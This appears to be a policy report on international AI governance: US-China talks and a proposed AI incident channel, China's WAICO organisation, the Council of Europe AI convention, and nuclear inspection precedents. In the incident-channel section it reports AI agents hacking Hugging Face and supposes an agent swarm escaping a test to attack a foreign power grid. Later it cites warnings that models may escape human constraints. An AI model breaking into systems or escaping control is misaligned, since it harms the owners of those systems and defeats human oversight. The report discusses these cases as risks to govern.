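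The companies that cooperate most, however, tend to be those that already take testing seriously. In the 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F. The index relies largely on what companies disclose, so some of the low grades may reflect secrecy rather than a lack of testing. An inspector with a right of entry could find out which, but a voluntary tester can examine only the companies that invite it.

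A bad test result does not oblige a company to do anything either. When the US government wanted to stop a model, it used export-control law instead. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5, days after its public release. The government could act quickly because Anthropic is an American company, and it has no such power over a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou.

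Open weights add to this imbalance. American and British officials can download most leading Chinese models and examine them in detail, but only after release. The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese testers cannot do the same unless the developers give them access. A reciprocal testing agreement would therefore require more of American companies than of Chinese ones, at least for models already released.

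## Talks and incident reporting between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI directly. They held their first formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The officials apparently did not discuss nuclear weapons there, but Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary included the same point. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The leaders did not arrange follow-up talks or a way to verify compliance.

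The Geneva talks did not become a regular series. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue and described it as the first official one under President Trump.

Trump and Xi had raised the idea in Beijing in mid-May. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two sides' accounts of the whole summit and found that Washington emphasised deals while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. The governments did not formalise the AI dialogue until September.

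### The agreement of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (AP, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

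On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Trump and Xi still met at the White House on 24 September, and their governments published nearly identical accounts of the meeting's results on AI.

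| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |

The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement, and the ministry continued to write "AI". A Chinese spokesperson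 said only that China respected the American choice of words, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Neither government promised to limit or test anything. The dialogue is for discussion, and the channel, if it works, would pass on information about individual incidents. According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because they were so far behind, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators had argued the opposite before the summit, saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race.

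### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That link was a pair of teleprinters. The 1963 agreement that created it was short, but specified the equipment and the cable route and made each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for AI.

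A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Straits Times. Suppose a similar swarm escaped from an American test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from the United States and might reasonably assume it was deliberate. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and help the engineers stop the agents, but only if the two governments had already agreed on four points.

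| Point to settle | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Without a definition, either side can decide that its own accident does not qualify | The US proposal covered incidents affecting national security, but the published agreement has no definition |
| Who calls whom | A warning at 3 a.m. has to reach someone who can act on it | No office or official named |
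| How fast | A swarm can spread in minutes, while officials may want days to investigate | Bessent has spoken of rapid warnings, without a deadline |
| What each side shares | The other side needs technical details to defend itself | Nothing |

The last point is probably the hardest. To help the power company, American officials might have to reveal which weaknesses the agents had exploited, which China could then use elsewhere. The recipient also has to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident. The recipient has to accept the call, too. China's defence ministry declined one from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

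In their October 2026 essay *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote that the governments may not know about an incident in the first place. They said no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. An agreement between the White House and AI companies commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents but cannot impose them.

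The US government also has little capacity of its own to examine an incident. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. The British institute has almost $90 million, although Lee and Hedlin note that British developers release far fewer notable models than American ones.

China has the reverse problem. Its government can order companies to hand over almost anything, but several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and some of them lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that have no right to demand a company's internal logs. An incident at a Chinese laboratory might therefore pass through several offices before anyone with authority to call Washington understood it. Lee and Hedlin's point is strong because each government could fix its own problem without the other's consent.

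VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that as of mid-November 2026 the channel was not yet operating and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government had announced a change by early December.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the leaders' third meeting of the year, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). VOA reported that he also expected the two sides to work out in Shenzhen how to share methods for testing advanced systems. Sharing these methods would have been an advance because China is outside the network of government testing institutes.

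The published result was much more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship in general, not specifically for AI. Xinhua reported nothing about testing, the incident channel or military AI. The White House had not yet published an account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

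It is unclear whether officials held the November session of the dialogue separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. In September, The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" as that meeting (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

Everything else about AI came from American officials speaking afterwards. On 20 November Trump said he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

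The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. One was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is far weaker, because an officer could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose thousands of targets for the rest of the day.

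None of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. It covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but both governments had put that statement in writing. Both governments also have reasons to prefer a loose version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Liao warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

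As of 5 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), so anything new on AI will more likely come from the two leaders than from the group.

### What each government wants from international rules

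Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, but in Shenzhen he said that "we have to watch it". Frudd quotes him as telling Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue on super intelligence but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

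These statements are more consistent than they sound. The administration accepts arrangements that it negotiates with its main rival and can leave at any time, but it rejects an institution with authority over American companies. It also intends to keep the American lead in AI, and it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Bessent thinks the danger comes largely from China. Frudd quotes him as telling CNBC that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. A government that expects only the other side to cause incidents will design a poor channel for reporting its own.

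In July, China's ambassador Fu Cong stated his country's position that the UN should be the main place for governing AI. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. Xi told Trump in September that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He was probably alluding to export controls, among other things.

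The Straits Times reported that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. An equal slowdown could do this, because it would preserve the American lead for as long as the slowdown lasted. But China's government has sent officials from its internet regulator and its planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, Delo's Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's essay.

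In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay went further than Chinese officials usually do, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards such risks as a Western preoccupation, but it does not commit the Chinese government to a slowdown or to inspections.

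### A first step or a substitute

The case for starting with the United States and China is mostly practical. No wider body can restrain frontier AI if either refuses, and two governments can agree faster than the UN's 193 members. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told The Straits Times that nobody expected one meeting to solve everything and that substance would follow once the two sides trusted each other. Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank saw the new working groups and crisis channels as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

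Nuclear history offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, then presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in August 1967. The other countries then secured changes. But the superpowers had chosen to bring their draft to a wider forum, and they wanted other states to join.

As of 2026, the current US administration has ruled out letting the dialogue grow into a global body, since Kratsios insists that it must never drift towards global governance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

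The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'* reports that the Shenzhen meetings, which included a three-way summit with President Vladimir Putin, raised concern among smaller states that the major powers would decide matters affecting them without them. An AI incident could easily hit a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya, and neither the United States nor China has said it would pass a warning on to other countries. In September, OpenAI asked for secure channels among governments "worldwide", which would be more useful to those countries than a bilateral one.

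Talks between the United States and China are worth having even if they lead to nothing larger, because a misread incident between the two countries could be the most dangerous kind. China also works through its new organisation in Shanghai and the UN. The United States has been closing its other channels, and it objected to the UN's draft resolution on AI within a week of the Shenzhen meeting.

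## The Shanghai AI organisation and the Council of Europe convention, two treaties without penalties

China's organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based on a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which governments began signing in 2024, is also a treaty. Unlike the summit declarations, both treaties create duties for the states that ratify them, but neither provides for inspectors, a tribunal or penalties.

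### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The short text said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. It opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, terms that Chinese officials often apply to US export controls. It also called for a risk-based testing system and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

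Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese government published a 13-point action plan on global AI governance the same day, covering infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. Xi promoted the organisation at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. He said it could draw up international rules and help make AI a public good, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). President Putin backed the plan in talks with Xi in February 2026 (Interfax, 2026).

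No country had formally announced that it would join WAICO until 29 signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. They included Russia, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Guterres attended the ceremony and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. The initiative had referred to talks within the UN, however, and WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes.

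Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) lists all eight. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had put the number of founding members at 38, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Sytnik, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

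### What the agreement provides

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through its main articles. The stated purposes are to make AI available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to close the gap between countries and to address risks together. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Within that limit, it has six tasks:

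- run a platform that matches members' supply and demand;
- help countries build up their AI skills and capacity;
- align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source development;
- promote global governance of AI, in line with the work of the UN;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

A health ministry that wanted software for reading X-rays, for example, might use the platform to find a supplier in another member state.

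WAICO has two main organs, a council and a secretariat. The council meets in plenary session once a year and elects its own chair. Each member has one vote, and at least two-thirds of the members must be present. They first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. In a council of 38, at least 26 members must attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. China has no veto, unlike in the UN Security Council, so the other members could in principle outvote it.

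Members pay yearly dues on a scale based on their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The council may adjust the scale to reflect a country's level of development and ability to pay. It may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort WAICO's purposes. The organisation can also earn income from joint projects. A member may leave after giving at least a year's notice, but still owes any unpaid dues.

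If members disagree about the agreement, they must consult each other. Sytnik points out that it does not provide for compulsory arbitration.

WAICO clearly has two of the six functions of an international body, discussion and rule-setting. It has no permanent scientific body to assess evidence, although the council could create one. It cannot check compliance, judge violations or impose penalties. The agreement also contains hardly any duties about AI itself, so a member would not break any rule in the text if its companies released a dangerous model the day after it ratified.

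Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will later produce "hard law" in the form of binding principles and guidelines that need no further treaty. Its voting rule would make this easier than in bodies that can act only by consensus. But China's state news agency, Xinhua, assured prospective members in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that joining would not unnecessarily constrain their AI development or affect their cooperation with third parties. A majority that imposed strict rules would also risk the other members leaving a year later.

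The same Xinhua report lists three priorities for WAICO's first period of work: building capacity in developing countries, matching supply and demand in practical projects, and supporting the UN's role in a fairer system of governance. None of them involves testing models, although Xi's 2023 initiative called for it.

### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with so few members, WAICO could start work as hardly more than a bilateral arrangement. In a council of three, any two members could make every decision.

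China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Xinhua. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning organisation, so it was not yet operating.

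Russia followed with a government decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, which Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. The decree "accepts" the agreement, which normally has the same effect in international law as ratifying it. It instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

The agreement probably had no legal force by early December 2026, even for China and Russia. Three states must ratify it, and no third was publicly known to have done so. The Russian business site Klerk reported that the agreement would enter into force on 26 November 2026, but it gave the same date for the decree, and the date almost certainly applies only to the decree. With 36 other founding members, the third ratification may not take long.

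### Who stayed out

None of the G7 countries or EU member states has joined WAICO. The EU has less reason to join than most, since it already has its own detailed AI law. Several large developing countries are also absent, which is more awkward for an organisation that claims to be responding to the Global South's call. According to Sytnik, seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, signed the agreement: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which 29 countries had founded on the eve of that conference.

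India itself wants to speak for poorer countries and pursued this by hosting the New Delhi summit. Sytnik thinks India might join WAICO if it gave members real influence over decisions. The question may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS. Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer.

Some governments also have to consider their relations with Washington. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore belong to it, and Singapore was still considering China's invitation when Sytnik wrote. Saudi Arabia relies on direct agreements with American companies for its AI infrastructure.

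Kazakhstan has tried to belong to both groups, joining Pax Silica in June 2026 and signing the WAICO agreement in July. Its official reasons for joining WAICO were access to other countries' experience, stronger AI capabilities and a smaller technological gap, according to the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz (2026). Caixin Global reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai and offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

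The WAICO agreement allows this double membership. But Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning to countries that they could lose their place in the American coalition, Pax Silica, if they also join the rival Chinese system. The warning was only a draft when she wrote, and Pax Silica had no procedure for expelling a member on these grounds. If the United States carried out the threat, the first penalty connected with WAICO would be for joining it rather than for breaking its rules.

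The threat would be serious, because Pax Silica covers the chips and other hardware that China finds hardest to supply. It could also backfire. A country forced to choose may decide that China is the more dependable partner, especially if it already runs Chinese open-weight models and expects few American chips. For Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia, leaving WAICO would also strain diplomatic relations.

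### Help for poorer countries or Chinese influence

Supporters of WAICO can point to a gap in what the UN offers. The UN gives 193 states a place to discuss principles, but it does not provide chips, cloud computing or the right to use a model, and its proposed AI fund is still waiting for a decision. WAICO's tasks are closer to what many governments asked for before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where they ranked capacity-building first. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the Shanghai conference that developing countries needed broader access to advanced models and computing power.

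China has offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over the next five years, according to Caixin Global. It has also offered to set up AI application centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to supply its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries.

The weather system could save lives in places with poor forecasts. The training programme is small, with 1,000 places a year for some 130 developing countries, or about eight per country. China has not announced a comparable offer of computing power, which its own developers are short of. Xi made these promises on behalf of China, not WAICO, so China could fulfil them without the organisation, and dropping them would not breach the agreement.

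The first objections to WAICO concern its location and staff. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and China's government is the depositary, the official keeper of the treaty. Members have equal votes in the council, but Sytnik argues that they will not have an equal part in preparing its decisions, because the secretariat will do much of that work. The agreement says that the choice of chair and staff should take account of different regions, but it does not require posts to rotate between them. It also does not limit the share of the budget that one donor may provide, or require a public register of contributions or a procedure for conflicts of interest. The UN's Scientific Panel does have to name its donors, although Tucker and colleagues criticised it for disclosing too little about them.

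Standards are the other route to influence. China has spent years promoting its own technical standards through expert committees, mutual recognition agreements, and the terms of contracts and aid programmes, and WAICO would give it another place to do so. If members adopted a test for medical software that resembled a Chinese national standard, Chinese suppliers would already meet it and their competitors would have to adapt. Sytnik also asks whether WAICO will become a bargaining chip in China's dealings with the United States. She sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS and wants Russia to take part, so her doubts are harder to dismiss as Western hostility. She advises Moscow to treat WAICO as one option among several and keep talking to other leaders in AI.

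Russia, like China, has commercial motives for membership. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

WAICO could serve both poorer countries and China, though much of the argument about it assumes that it must be one or the other. A training course can be useful to an engineer in Laos and also leave her more familiar with Chinese tools than with American ones. Western aid programmes often work the same way. The first budget and senior appointments will be better evidence of whose interests WAICO serves than the voting rules. If China pays for most of the work and its nationals run the secretariat, other members will find it difficult to vote against China.

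The dispute matters less for controlling dangerous AI than for trade and diplomacy, because WAICO could treat all 38 members fairly and still have no way to find out what any developer was doing.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states that include all EU countries. An expert group began studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019, and a committee set up in 2022 negotiated the text, according to Samaa TV. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit.

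The convention, unlike the WAICO agreement, contains duties about AI itself. Governments must keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from the design of a system to its retirement. They must follow principles such as transparency, equality and privacy. They must also assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies for people whose rights AI has seriously harmed. For instance, if an automated system refuses someone a welfare payment, that person should be able to learn enough about the decision to contest it.

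The duties are looser for private companies. Each government must address the risks from private use of AI, but it can either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take other suitable measures.

The convention exempts much of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, except where testing could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*. A laboratory training a model with dangerous abilities could therefore be largely exempt.

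Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL who worked on the text with other civil society groups, complained that negotiators had "watered down" the convention into a vague list of principles. Vagueness is a problem even in a treaty without penalties, because if the treaty does not define how much transparency is enough, almost any government can report that it has provided it.

The convention's main international check is a report that each party must submit within two years of joining, and periodically after that, describing what it has done to carry out its duties. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the member governments, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. The Conference has no inspectors to verify the reports.

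| Function | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | No permanent scientific body | Governments exchange information |
| Discuss | Yes, in the council | Yes, in the Conference of the Parties |
| Set rules | Can align rules and standards | Contains duties, and the Conference can add recommendations |
| Check compliance | No | Only through governments' own reports |
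| Judge violations | No | No international ruling |
| Impose costs | No | No international penalty |

Any enforcement of the convention happens within each country. Every party must have effective and independent domestic oversight, and people can seek a remedy from national authorities or courts. This could work reasonably well in countries with strong courts, but it offers little protection where the government controls the courts, and no outside body can intervene.

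### Ratification and China's absence

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. As of June, almost two years after the ceremony in Vilnius, the register gave no date of entry into force.

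The United States is unlikely to help. President Biden's administration signed the convention, but President Trump opposes any global regulation of AI.

China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. The convention's preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states "that share the same values", which in this context means human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Once the convention is in force, a country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help negotiate it can join only by invitation. Every existing party must agree to the invitation, so any one of them could keep China out.

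WAICO is much easier to join. Any state may apply, whatever its political system, and its council approves applications. The United States could probably join. Because WAICO is so open, its members have agreed on very little. The Council of Europe's negotiators could write duties on democracy and the rule of law partly because China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

Georgia signed the convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in July 2026. It should have no trouble complying with both, since the WAICO agreement hardly restricts how a member uses AI.

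## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors catch violations, and what follows

Unlike WAICO and the Council of Europe convention, the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes have inspectors. People who design controls for AI often borrow from these regimes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites both as inspiration for a system that would limit the computing power available for training AI. Inspectors in both regimes have caught governments breaking their promises, but the consequences depended on other governments.

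### The nuclear duty and the accounts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). In return, Article IV recognises these countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

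Each state must then conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in the country. The state measures what it receives, produces, ships and loses, and declares its holdings and facilities to the agency, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Inspectors check the declaration against the operator's records, weigh and sample the material, and put seals and cameras on storage areas so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits.

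The method resembles a financial audit. If a plant has received 100 kg of uranium and shipped 60 kg, it should have 40 kg left. If inspectors find only 35 kg, they need to know whether the other 5 kg is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or material diverted to a weapons programme. The agency's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

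Accounting works only for material inspectors know about. In the 1980s Iraq ran part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site where inspectors regularly visited other buildings. Its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into additional places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

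The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it changes what the IAEA can conclude about a state. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material the state had declared.

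The IAEA's safeguards system is fairly small. In 2023 it had 848 staff and a regular budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions. The staff covered 1,367 facilities and other locations, using 1,376 surveillance cameras and 1,768 commercial satellite images. About 275 inspectors regularly work in the field, according to the IAEA. The whole agency, which also promotes nuclear technology, has around 2,500 employees and a budget of €384 million, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*.

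### From a finding to the Security Council

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute sets out what follows when inspectors find a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
2. The board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and calls on the state to correct it at once.
3. The board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
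4. If the state still fails to act within a reasonable time, the board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

Article XIX also allows the General Conference, in which all members sit, to suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties are mild. Losing technical help may hurt a country that relies on the agency for its research reactor, but it will hardly deter a government prepared to pay for a bomb.

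The board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto, so China can vote against a finding but cannot block it alone. The Statute promises inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need for their work. In practice, safeguards agreements define that access more narrowly, and inspectors cannot force their way into a site.

### Iran's first referral

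In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Building Natanz in secret was probably not a violation, because Iran's agreement then required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors who followed up in 2003 found that Iran had imported uranium and experimented with enrichment for years without declaring either.

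Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate first, so the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with China and Russia in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions in December 2006, which it tightened in 2007, 2008 and 2010. China and Russia voted for all four sanctions resolutions after negotiating softer terms. American and European restrictions on oil and banking, which needed no Council vote, did more economic damage than the UN sanctions.

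In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and for several years the deal gave inspectors unusually good access. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

### The undeclared sites

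The case that led to Iran's second referral began when inspectors found processed uranium in dust samples from places that Iran had never declared, even though Iran had cleaned the sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate. Iran replied that it had already declared everything it was required to.

The IAEA board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, records inspectors' conclusion that three undeclared locations (Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad) had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors also concluded that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. The agency did not know where it had gone, and still could not account for some uranium from metal-production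 experiments in 1995–2000.

The board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia voting against. Iran had failed to explain the particles, so the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that inability is enough to justify a report to the Security Council, even though the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Without this rule, a state could avoid a finding just by withholding information from inspectors.

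Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. The attacks punished Iran much faster than any UN procedure could have, but they also left the inspectors knowing less. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons need. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but does not know how much survived in total.

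### Sanctions that return without a vote to impose them

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that a Security Council veto might one day protect Iran, so they included a way to restore sanctions that a veto could not block, which diplomats call "snapback". As UN News (2025) explains, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, which started a 30-day clock. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto.

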